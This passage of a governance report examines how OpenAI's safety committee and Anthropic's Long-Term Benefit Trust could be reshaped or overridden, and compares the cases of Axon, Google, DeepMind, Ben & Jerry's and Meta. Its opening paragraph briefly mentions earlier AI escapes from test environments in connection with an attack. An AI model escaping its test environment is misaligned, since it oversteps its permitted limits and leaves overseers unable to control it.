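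The coalition also gave a rating of "potentially noncompliant" on the duty to put the mission first in safety decisions. It argued that the Hugging Face attack had been foreseeable and avoidable, and it wanted to know whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier escapes from test environments. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack. The rating is probably as strong as the evidence allows, because a serious failure doesn't prove that directors put profit first. The third possible failure concerned the independence of directors with business ties to OpenAI.

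The coalition also criticised changes to the rules that determine when a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI had not updated its main rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, since April 2025, so the rulebook did not include the committee's power to stop a release. In May 2026 the company published a second rulebook, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The coalition considers this one weaker, partly because it largely leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Preparedness Framework remains in force, and OpenAI said in August that it would update it.

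Rewriting such a framework can change which risks reach the committee and how serious they appear, even if its members stay the same. The attorneys general anticipated part of this problem when they let the committee halt a model that meets every threshold. To use that power, the members have to recognise a danger that the company's rules treat as acceptable, and they may have no staff of their own to help them find it.

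## Who can change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and how has it been changed?

Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's safety committee is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Its main job is to elect most of Anthropic's directors, and it cannot halt the release of a model as OpenAI's committee can. Anyone who wanted to reverse a safety decision by packing the trust would have to change the trustees, wait for them to change the directors, and then rely on those directors to overrule the company's executives.

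Changing the trust is slower than adding a member to OpenAI's committee, and management controls less of the process. But Anthropic's founders and employees, acting together, can apparently overrule the trust under a share structure that the company adopted for its stock market listing in November 2026.

### From trustees to directors

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new members. They consult Anthropic when choosing them, according to the company's announcement of an appointment in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic can therefore give its views on candidates but has no formal vote.

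The trust's power over the board comes from a single share of a special class, Class T. This share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. The share carries no vote on other stockholder matters and no right to profits.

Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. The directors oversee the executives, who decide how to build and release Claude. The trustees advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially about the risks of AI.

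The LessWrong writer loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that the company's charter required it to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. This was presumably to give the trust's directors time to object.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, credits the trust with broader powers, including the power to block important company decisions. That may be true of a few structural changes. For example, the charter barred anyone from converting the Class T share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. But the claim is not a good description of the trust's role in releasing a model.

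### A board with an empty seat

Anthropic's board had seven seats in early October 2026, and loops worked out who had filled each one.

| Seats | Elected by | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
| 2 | Common stockholders | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president) |
| 1 | Investors holding voting preferred stock | Yasmin Razavi |

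The seat had been vacant since May, when Jay Kreps resigned, probably because of a conflict of interest. The vacancy mattered because the charter gave the chief executive the deciding vote if the directors split evenly, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

The trust's directors could outvote the others four to three when all seven board seats were filled. After one of them resigned, the same division would produce a three-to-three tie, which Dario Amodei would decide. The trust still had the right to elect a majority of the board, and the trustees could restore that majority at any time by filling the empty seat.

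The trust has often been slow to fill board seats. In 2023 Anthropic planned for it to elect a growing portion of the board and eventually a majority. A commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a discussion of the charter that began in 2024, thought the trust was probably already entitled to three of the board's then five seats, because the company had raised more than $6 billion. The trust's first appointee, Kreps, joined in 2024, and Hastings did not join until 2025. If the commenter was right, the trust went a year or more without using all its seats. Narasimhan joined on 14 April 2026, and even if that appointment filled the last of the trust's four seats, they stayed full for only a few weeks.

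Roosevelt's method of adding seats would not work well against this board. The October filing gives the trust a majority of the "authorized members", meaning all seats, filled or empty. Enlarging the board from seven to nine would therefore give the trust a fifth director. But because the rule counts empty seats, the trust could lose its majority of sitting directors when one of its own seats is vacant.

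### The failsafe of 2023

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it also described a failsafe, which both critics and supporters call a kill switch. The failsafe allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who helped design the trust described the failsafe as one of three ways to amend the arrangement, meant to protect stockholders against the trustees' actions. They said the majority required would grow over time because Anthropic would have more experience with the trust, and because a firm commitment would matter more as its technology became more powerful.

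The public descriptions did not specify how large that majority had to be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post first published by AI Lab Watch, objected that stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the trust on terms that outsiders could not check. It also argued that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

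The missing percentage mattered because a two-thirds requirement could have let a few big investors and the founders end the trust, while a 90 percent requirement would have let any group with more than a tenth of the votes prevent that. In the charter, loops found nothing that let stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October 2026.

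On 26 October Anthropic published the agreement as one of 33 exhibits to its filing. Until then, people outside the company had been judging the trust for more than three years without seeing its main rules. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the agreement beside a separate one among the founders.

The "Voting Agreement" that the charter referred to may still be missing. The trust had apparently joined it, and loops thought it could require the trust to choose directors in certain ways. Rijo's inventory of the exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement but nothing called a voting agreement. Private companies' voting agreements commonly end when the companies go public, so this one may no longer matter.

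### Five classes of stock

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes to help shield them from outside shareholders' pressure. Anthropic's leaders had never had such votes. By September the company was asking shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

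The October filing set out five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | General votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% in total, from one share | No |
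| T | The trust | None, but its one share elects most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The offering went ahead on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described the same division of power that day, with 50.1 percent of general votes for the founders and a majority of directors for the trust. Several suppliers also bought shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Google's purchase at about $10 billion.

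The Class F share carries the right to elect every director whom the trust doesn't choose. On a seven-member board with four trust seats, the founders would control the other three, and public shareholders would normally decide none of them. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one person or group has more than half the votes for directors.

A majority of the founders decides how to cast the Class F share's votes, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If the founders cannot agree, those votes follow the split among Class A shares. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for ninety days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

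So four people can cast 50.1 percent of the general vote while all seven founders remain, and two could do so if only three were left. The founders' voting power far exceeds their ownership. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the seven own roughly a tenth of the company, judging by Lichtenberg's figure of 846.8 million shares for 5 percent. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but doing so would not reduce their power over the Class F share.

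Chief executive Dario Amodei may keep some votes even after the shares have gone to charity. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies, contracts that let Amodei vote shares belonging to two charities. Those votes add little while the founders agree, but they could matter if the founders deadlocked and the Class F share had to follow the Class A vote.

### Who can now overrule the trust

The founders' 50.1 percent is not enough to remove the trust's directors, because the Class F share has no vote on those directors. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from a close reading of the filing that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees".

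Both the founders, voting through their Class F share, and the employees, presumably voting through Class E, therefore have to agree. Mowshowitz's summary does not list public shareholders or the trustees among those who must consent, and it does not give the share of employees required. A bare majority would be much easier to get than four-fifths, particularly if staff were divided over the dispute.

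The 2023 failsafe let a large majority of stockholders override the trust, and many of them were investors who might want faster growth. Under the new structure, the people with that power work at the company or helped found it. Investors who dislike a cautious board now seem less able to end the trust by themselves, while founders who dislike the trust's directors may have a better chance of doing so if their employees support them.

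OpenAI's November 2023 crisis suggests that employees may not be much of an obstacle. Over 90 percent of its staff signed the letter demanding Sam Altman's return, a share that would satisfy almost any threshold. Anthropic's employees might behave differently in a dispute about safety, since many joined for the company's stated mission, but nobody has tested this.

Management also partly controls who can vote on the trust. Anthropic issues Class E stock to its employees, so hiring adds voters. Rijo reports that employees who join a competitor lose the stock, so someone who left for another AI company over a safety dispute would lose any vote on the trust's future.

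The table below shows how several changes would affect a hypothetical four-to-three vote in which the trust's directors blocked something management wanted. It assumes seven seats, directors who side with whoever elected them, and the tie-breaking rule that loops described in October.

| Change | Who has to act | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Two more seats on the board | The trust would elect one of them | 5–4, still blocked |
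| A trust-elected director leaves and nobody fills the seat | Only the departing director, if the trustees then delay | 3–3, and the chief executive decides |
| The trust replaces one director with a supporter of management | Enough trustees to agree on it | 4–3 for management |
| The founders and employees overrule the trust | The Class F share and enough Class E votes | Depends on who then chooses the directors |

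Leaving a seat empty is the easiest of these changes to make, because nobody would have to vote for it or defend it in public, and it could happen by accident.

### Trustees since 2023

The trust began with five trustees. By October 2026 only its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was still there, and four more people had joined.

| Trustee | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah | Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | Still serving |
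| Jason Matheny | RAND, a policy research organisation | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 | By July 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Effective Ventures, a group of charities | 2023 | By July 2026 |
| Richard Fontaine | Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Former California Supreme Court justice | January 2026 | August 2026 |
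| Ben Bernanke | Former Federal Reserve chairman | July 2026 | Still serving |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | October 2026 | Still serving |

Matheny left the Trust to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to join the US government's AI safety institute. Christiano now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, so he has served on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety boards.

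After Matheny and Christiano left, the trust had three of its five members from April 2024 until Fontaine's appointment in June 2025. 杨, in the Chinese news report *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, listed Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar and Bernanke as the trustees in July 2026 and noted that Anthropic planned to add one more. Cuéllar left in August, which reduced the trust to three members again until Stubbs joined in October. One seat was still vacant when the company filed to go public.

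If the trustees decide by simple majority, two of them could have chosen a new member during those periods, while a full trust would need three. Each new member then helps elect later trustees, so a small group that fills seats slowly can have a lasting influence on the trust, even if it never intends to exclude anyone.

The trustees were responsible for the delays, at least formally. Unlike the Congress of 1866, Anthropic's management has no known power to keep seats empty. It could slow the trustees during consultation by objecting to names or answering slowly, but no public evidence suggests that it did. It may simply take a long time to find prominent people who will give up any financial interest in a company worth over a trillion dollars.

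### A trustee becomes an executive

Cuéllar was a trustee for about seven months and helped decide who would oversee Anthropic's executives. In August 2026 he left to become an executive himself, as the company's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

When Anthropic hires a trustee, it creates a vacancy without a vote to remove that person. This is a little like the 1937 pension law, which made it easier for Justice Willis Van Devanter to retire. Unlike Roosevelt, who could nominate Van Devanter's successor, Anthropic could not choose Cuéllar's. The remaining trustees elected Stubbs, a scientist with long experience in academia and government laboratories.

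A more lasting problem is that the prospect of a job at Anthropic could influence the remaining trustees. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. Even without equity, a trustee who hopes to work there later may be less willing to oppose its leaders. A waiting period between leaving the trust and joining the company would reduce that temptation. Cuéllar was still on the July list of trustees, so there was little time for one in his case.

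No public evidence links Cuéllar's move to a disagreement. He was already planning to leave the presidency of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace when he joined the trust. Anthropic had an obvious use for his experience in law and international affairs, and the qualities that made him a good trustee may also have made him valuable to the company.

### Two readings of the design

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an attempt to adapt the company's governance to the challenges of transformative AI. Ordinary stockholders elect directors to look after their investment. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has to weigh its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The trustees, who cannot profit from a rising share price, are supposed to choose directors who will take those duties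 seriously.

The designers' lawyers called the trust "a kind of modest experiment", which helps to explain the failsafe. Without it, a mistake in the rules or misconduct by the trustees could have been almost impossible to correct, which is a serious argument for some override. The 2023 critics replied that if stockholders could end the trust whenever it obstructed them, it offered little protection in the disputes Anthropic had created it for.

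Both views depended on how hard the override would be to use, which is why the secrecy of the agreement was so damaging. A demanding threshold would have supported the company's case, and publishing it would have done little harm. Publication in October 2026 removed the objection about secrecy, but the structure had changed by then. Critics now have to judge whether founders and employees together are an independent enough check.

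Mowshowitz separately argues that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. The current membership gives this some support. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants in trustees, but the four people serving in October were known mainly for work in global health, national security, economics and physics. Christiano, the founding trustee best known for technical AI safety research, had left two and a half years earlier.

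Trustees can choose a good director without evaluating a model themselves, but they need to recognise when the directors they chose have failed to control a technical risk. Trustees without experience in the field may depend on the company's own account. Their one regular opportunity to express the trust's view in public is a commentary at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to issue every year. Anthropic publishes that report, whereas Roosevelt had no control over Charles Evans Hughes's letter in 1937.

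Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. The Class F share would then expire, but the trust would keep its power to elect most of the board. The current choice of trustees therefore matters more than it may appear to while the founders are in charge.

### Has any change followed a safety dispute?

There is no public record of the trust clashing with Anthropic's management over a model or removing a director because of one. No change in its membership is known to have followed a decision against the company, which is also true of OpenAI's committee. The trust has had fewer chances than the committee to provoke a response, because its formal decisions are about people rather than models.

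Bernanke's appointment came closest in time to a safety dispute, but the dispute probably didn't prompt it. 杨 reports that in June 2026 Anthropic temporarily withdrew its Mythos and Fable models during a disagreement with the Trump administration over their cybersecurity, and Bernanke joined on 9 July. The disagreement was with the government, no one has reported that the trust took a position on it, and a single new trustee could not have changed the board. A likelier reason, which the article suggests, is that a famous central banker would reassure investors before the share offering.

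The founders' Class F share is a bigger change, and it deserves more suspicion because the people who benefit from it run the company. Going public gave them a plausible reason to want it, because founders with half the votes can refuse when impatient shareholders demand faster releases. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected the company to ask investors for patience during its first years on the market while it spent billions of dollars.

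The same votes would help the founders if the trust's directors were the ones asking for delay. The founders obtained this power before any known dispute of that kind, so on the public evidence it was not packing. They could use it later without new rules if enough employees supported them.

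## What happened when other companies' review bodies got in the way?

Other companies have had to deal with reviewing bodies that obstructed or embarrassed them, and five cases left enough of a record to compare.

| Body | Powers | What it did | The company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon's AI ethics board | Advice | Voted against a trial of armed drones | Announced armed drones for schools, and later formed a new council |
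| Google's external AI council | Advice | Nothing, as it never met | Dissolved it after nine days |
| DeepMind's health panel | Inspection and public reports | Questioned DeepMind's ties to Google | Ended it when the work moved to Google |
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | A contractual say over the brand, its social mission and donations | Tried to end sales in Israeli settlements, and proposed statements on Gaza | Overrode it, then changed the rules on who could serve |
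| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding rulings on individual posts, and advice on policy | Overturned many of Meta's decisions | Follows the rulings but rejects some of the advice |

### Axon announces the drones anyway

Axon makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras. In 2018 it set up an ethics board of outside specialists in policing, civil liberties and technology. The board could study planned products and publish recommendations, which Axon was free to reject. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon accepted the advice.

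In the spring of 2022 Axon consulted its ethics board about a small trial in which police would fly drones armed with Tasers. The board voted eight to four against it. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced that Axon would develop such drones to stop school shootings. The board had not reviewed this much larger plan.

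The eight-to-four vote did not bind Axon, so the company did not add the five supporters or replace the three opponents it would have needed to reverse it. The vote had not stopped the project, but three days of public criticism from the board and many others led Axon to pause it on 5 June. Nine of the twelve board members announced their resignations the next day.

Later that year Axon formed an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which also could only advise. The company did not have to carry over the old board's recommendations. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition.

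### Google ends a council and a panel

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. The council was due to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting. The dispute was entirely about who sat on the council, which had made no rulings against Google.

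The health panel at DeepMind, a London AI laboratory with the same parent company as Google, lasted longer. DeepMind recruited independent reviewers in 2016 to examine its health division, which built Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to signs of kidney injury in patients. The reviewers could question staff, inspect agreements with hospitals and publish an annual report, but they could not stop a project. In their 2018 report, they pressed DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its ties to its parent company.

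In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google and that the panel would end. The company said it had designed the panel for a British operation, not a global one. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had studied DeepMind's hospital agreements, objected that DeepMind had promised to keep patients' data separate from Google. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the data.

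There is no sign that DeepMind ended the panel over a particular finding, and a new owner may reasonably want a different kind of review. But the panel ended just as the relationship it had asked about became much closer.

### The board that came with Ben & Jerry's

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is the closest corporate parallel to 1937, because its owner was legally bound to heed the board on some subjects and could not simply dismiss its members. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the business in 2000 and agreed by contract to keep an independent board there. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) use the founding documents to describe the board's structure, and they warn against similar boards at AI companies. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the Ben & Jerry's disputes.

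The Ben & Jerry's board had eleven seats. Two were held by Unilever appointees, including the Ben & Jerry's chief executive, and nine were for independent directors, who elected their own successors. Unilever controlled finance and operations, while the board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of the brand. A majority of the board could stop the chief executive from using the trademark in ways it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity.

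The contract also protected the independent directors' seats. The owner had to remove one if a majority of them asked in writing, but the contract provided that it "shall not otherwise remove" any member. That wording appears in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief that the company's charitable foundation and the former directors filed together. The brief, which gives one side's account, quotes Unilever's former chief counsel, Ronald Soiefer, as saying of the board's permanence, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

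The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. In 2008, for example, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says it objected on social grounds and that Unilever gave way.

### Unilever overrides the board

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of the company selling its ice cream in Israel, because the licensee also sold it in Israeli settlements in occupied territory. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Fried and Reiter say Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion over a very short period, though the company also published disappointing results around that time.

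In June 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to the business there, including the Hebrew version of the brand name. It did not try to change the board. The board sued, and the two sides settled that December.

Fried and Reiter argue that the board exceeded its mandate. The founding documents described the social mission as "nonpartisan" and tied it to the company's history, which centred on matters such as sustainability and opposition to growth hormones in milk. This is a reasonable objection to relying on the social mission, but it is less persuasive against the board's separate power over the trademark, which covered licensing. Because the parties settled, no court decided the point.

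In a second lawsuit, filed in November 2024, the directors accused Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and withholding payments it had promised in the settlement. Unilever denied censoring the company. BakeryAndSnacks' *Unilever slams Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit* (2025) reports that it also denied the directors' right to sue it or to issue statements on "controversial and divisive topics". Unilever had already won part of the argument over donations in March 2024, when an arbitrator found that it had acted reasonably in rejecting two charities chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal.

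The directors claim that the owner was already planning to change the board. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation brief, Peter ter Kulve, then head of Unilever's ice cream business, told the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's in February 2024, "You need to fix your board." He allegedly added that he would get rid of the directors, or fire the chief executive, if they did not change. No court has yet tested the claim, but if he said this, it is the closest parallel in these cases to Roosevelt's radio address of March 1937.

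### Three days in December

Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, on 6 December 2025, with ter Kulve as chief executive. Magnum had told investors that the separation would not change how Ben & Jerry's was governed. Within days it adopted new governance documents, and most of the changes below followed between 12 and 15 December.

| Change | Method | Effect |
|---|---|---|
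| A nine-year limit that counted years already served | Removal | Mittal had to leave at once, and Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson by the end of the year |
| A requirement to sign Magnum's code of conduct | Removal | The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign |
| Refusal to seat Chris Miller, whom the independent directors had nominated | Appointment | The independent directors could not replace a departing colleague |
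| New quorum rules | Quorum | The board could meet with no independent director present, according to the former directors |

Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight members were gone by late January. The two who stayed had links to the parent company and to Unilever, which was still a major shareholder.

The term limit alone would not have given Magnum control. Removing three of the six independent directors would have left three, or four with Miller, against two company appointees. The code of conduct removed the remaining three, and the quorum rule let the board act without them, so Magnum did not need to add seats.

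Like Roosevelt's age limit, the nine-year rule was neutral in form, and many companies limit how long directors can serve. But Magnum counted past service and applied the rule during a lawsuit over the board's powers, so everyone could see whom it would affect first. A limit that applied only to future appointments would have looked much more like ordinary board renewal.

The directors had previously worked under Unilever's code of business conduct, so having to follow the new parent's rules was not unusual in itself. But the former directors say Magnum's code would have given the company control over their personal phones and social media. They resigned, but their only other choice was to accept those terms.

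### The company's reasons

BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports Unilever's view that the departures resulted from lawfully applying governance rules. The companies also argued in court that they had amended the bylaws properly, that the new text "codified" existing requirements, and that the directors had waived their right to object.

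The legal dispute is about whether making a director ineligible is the same as removing one. The contract gave the directors one-year terms and barred the election of an "Ineligible Director", so it allowed some eligibility rules. But the directors say that it set no maximum length of service and that Unilever had not mentioned one in twenty-five years. They also cite an 1879 New York decision that a company cannot use its bylaws to take away a right secured by contract.

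The directors have the better argument on the wording they quote, because the clause on removal wouldn't protect them if the owner could define eligibility however it liked. Magnum might still persuade a court that the contract's definition of an ineligible director allows the new rules.

The companies also criticised Mittal personally. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum described her as "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". She has sued Unilever and Magnum for defamation, accusing them of trying to discredit her for supporting Palestinian rights.

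Accounts also conflict over an audit of the charitable foundation, where Mittal was a trustee. *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* (Alfred, 2026) reports that the audit found conflicts of interest and weak financial control. The former directors say that it found no wrongdoing and that Unilever has refused to give them the report. Outsiders cannot tell which account is accurate. Serious misconduct could justify replacing a chair, but it would not explain rules that also removed five other directors.

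The former directors allege that Unilever also offered Mittal an incentive to leave. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation brief, Unilever's general counsel promised her a prominent post at a well-funded nonprofit if she resigned and the directors dropped their case, and threatened to publicise the allegations if she refused. The 1937 pension law, by contrast, was open to every justice who qualified and required nothing beyond retirement.

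### What the court has decided

On 21 August 2026 Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever, and part of an eighth. He read the contract as giving neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He allowed the directors to challenge the new eligibility rules and to sue in their own names over missed payments. Magnum replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

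The judge said that the board's authority and the limits on its members' power to sue were "in tension" (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The contract gave the board duties to protect the company but gave its members no general right to sue on the company's behalf when the owner interfered. Ben & Jerry's could sue in its own name, but its owner chose the people who ran it.

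The ruling did not settle whether the December changes were lawful, but the board soon began to change in the way Magnum wanted. On 26 August Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). Co-founder Ben Cohen said the company had added them improperly. A spokesperson said the appointments gave the company "the right governance as per the merger agreement" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch*).

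The new directors have worked on civil rights, economic equality and free speech, so Magnum does not seem to have looked for opponents of the company's social mission. Their independence is harder to judge, partly because they know how their predecessors lost their seats. The contract was meant to let independent directors choose their successors, but all the earlier ones had gone. Magnum had reportedly planned to appoint a chair who would select the rest, while the former directors say it told The Wall Street Journal that it would appoint each one itself.

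Unilever also put financial pressure on the foundation by cutting off its funding, about $5 million a year, in June 2025. The foundation later won permission to join the lawsuit (McQuiston, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*, 2026). But it had to leave its offices in July 2026 and will suspend operations on 31 December unless a court rules in its favour (Vermont Business Magazine, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum*, 2026). The foundation expects the case to continue into 2027, so any victory may come after it has suspended operations.

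This is the only one of the five cases that looks like packing. The changes came during a dispute over the board's decisions, and the owner wrote the new rules, which removed every independent vote. The company denies that this was their purpose, and the court has not yet ruled on the eligibility rules.

### Meta's Oversight Board as a contrast

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, did more to separate its review body from management. The Oversight Board began work in 2020 and decides whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up. In 2019 the company put $130 million into a trust that pays for the board. The trustees formally appoint the board's members and can remove them for breaking a code of conduct, but not for their decisions in cases.

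The Oversight Board's public charter provides for at least eleven members and anticipated about forty, each serving up to three three-year terms. Changing the charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board, so Meta would need consent from the people whose positions it wanted to change. At Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, Magnum acted as if it could change the bylaws alone.

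Meta's Oversight Board has had roughly half of its expected forty members, so it could grow without changing its charter. Growth would do little to help Meta pack the board, because the company cannot fill the empty seats alone. No public evidence shows that Meta has used appointments or removals to reverse a decision.

Meta may also have less reason to change who sits on the board, because it can refuse the more burdensome part of a decision. The board's rulings on individual posts are binding, but its policy recommendations are not. In 2023 the board told Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the accounts.

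Meta also keeps some control through money and the questions it sends to the board. It promised the trust another $150 million in 2022, and the organisation supporting the board cut staff in 2024. The trust protects money Meta has already given, but the board will eventually need more.

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful content without consulting its Oversight Board. In April the board criticised the changes as hasty. The board's work has since widened in some respects. In late 2025 Meta asked it for advice on extending Community Notes, in which users add context to posts, beyond the United States. In January 2026 the board took its first case on the permanent disabling of an account.

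### Why none of them added seats

None of the five companies added members to a review body to outvote the existing ones. Axon ignored its review board and later replaced it, Google and DeepMind closed theirs, and the owners of Ben & Jerry's first overrode the independent directors and then replaced them. Meta did not change its review board's membership. OpenAI's 2023 crisis also ended with directors being replaced.

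Roosevelt wanted more justices because the Court's rulings bound him and he could not dismiss the justices he had. Few companies face both obstacles. A company can legally ignore an advisory board, and can often close one as easily as it created it. Ben & Jerry's had a board with real powers and protected members, but adding independent seats would not have helped its owner while the existing directors chose who filled them. Adding members makes the most sense when a body's votes bind the company, its members would be difficult or embarrassing to dismiss, and the company or its allies control appointments.

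Five cases are too few to show how common any of these methods is, and they are not a random sample. Except at Meta, which publishes its board's decisions, they became public because members resigned, employees protested, critics spoke out or somebody sued. A company that quietly added two sympathetic people to an internal committee might attract no attention, which may partly explain why none of these cases involves enlarging a review body.

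## Can a court or a government undo the packing of a safety board?

The former Ben & Jerry's directors sued in a federal court in Manhattan and relied mainly on a contract. A lawsuit over the safety board of OpenAI or Anthropic would more likely go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes without a jury. Both companies and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation are incorporated in Delaware. Judges there can cancel a change to a board even if the change complied with every written rule.

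That power rests on a 1971 case, Schnell v. Chris-Craft. Directors who expected a difficult election moved the annual meeting to an earlier date and a more remote place, which state law and the company's bylaws allowed. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the original date anyway, holding that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". Action is "inequitable" in this sense, roughly, when directors or a controlling owner misuse a power they hold partly for other people's benefit.

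### Boards that added two seats

The Delaware case most like Roosevelt's plan began on 30 December 1987. Blasius Industries owned 9.1 percent of Atlas, a mining company, and wanted Atlas to sell assets, borrow heavily and pay cash to shareholders. Blasius asked the other shareholders to enlarge Atlas's board from seven seats to fifteen, the most its charter allowed, and to elect eight people of Blasius's choice, who would have outnumbered the seven existing directors.

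Atlas's chief executive and its lawyer discussed whether to add one, two or eight directors, or none. The lawyer feared that a judge might forbid the change if the board waited for its regular meeting. The board met by telephone the next day, a week before that meeting, and added two directors. That left only six seats to fill, so Blasius could not gain immediate control even if a majority of shareholders supported it.

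In *Blasius Industries, Inc. v. Atlas Corporation*, Allen (1988) voided Atlas's expansion of its board. He did so even though he found that both new directors were sensible choices and that the board had acted in good faith, reasonably fearing that Blasius's plan would cause the company great injury. Directors needed a "compelling justification" for blocking a shareholder vote, and believing that they knew better who should sit on the board was not enough. Blasius still lost the shareholder vote.

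The timing helped prove why the board had added directors. The chief executive had approached one of the new directors in 1986, then did nothing more about it until the day Blasius presented its plan. When Blasius disclosed its stake, the chief executive wrote in his diary that "we must dilute these people down". Allen wrote that a court would have been very unlikely to intervene if the board had grown for reasons unrelated to Blasius's campaign.

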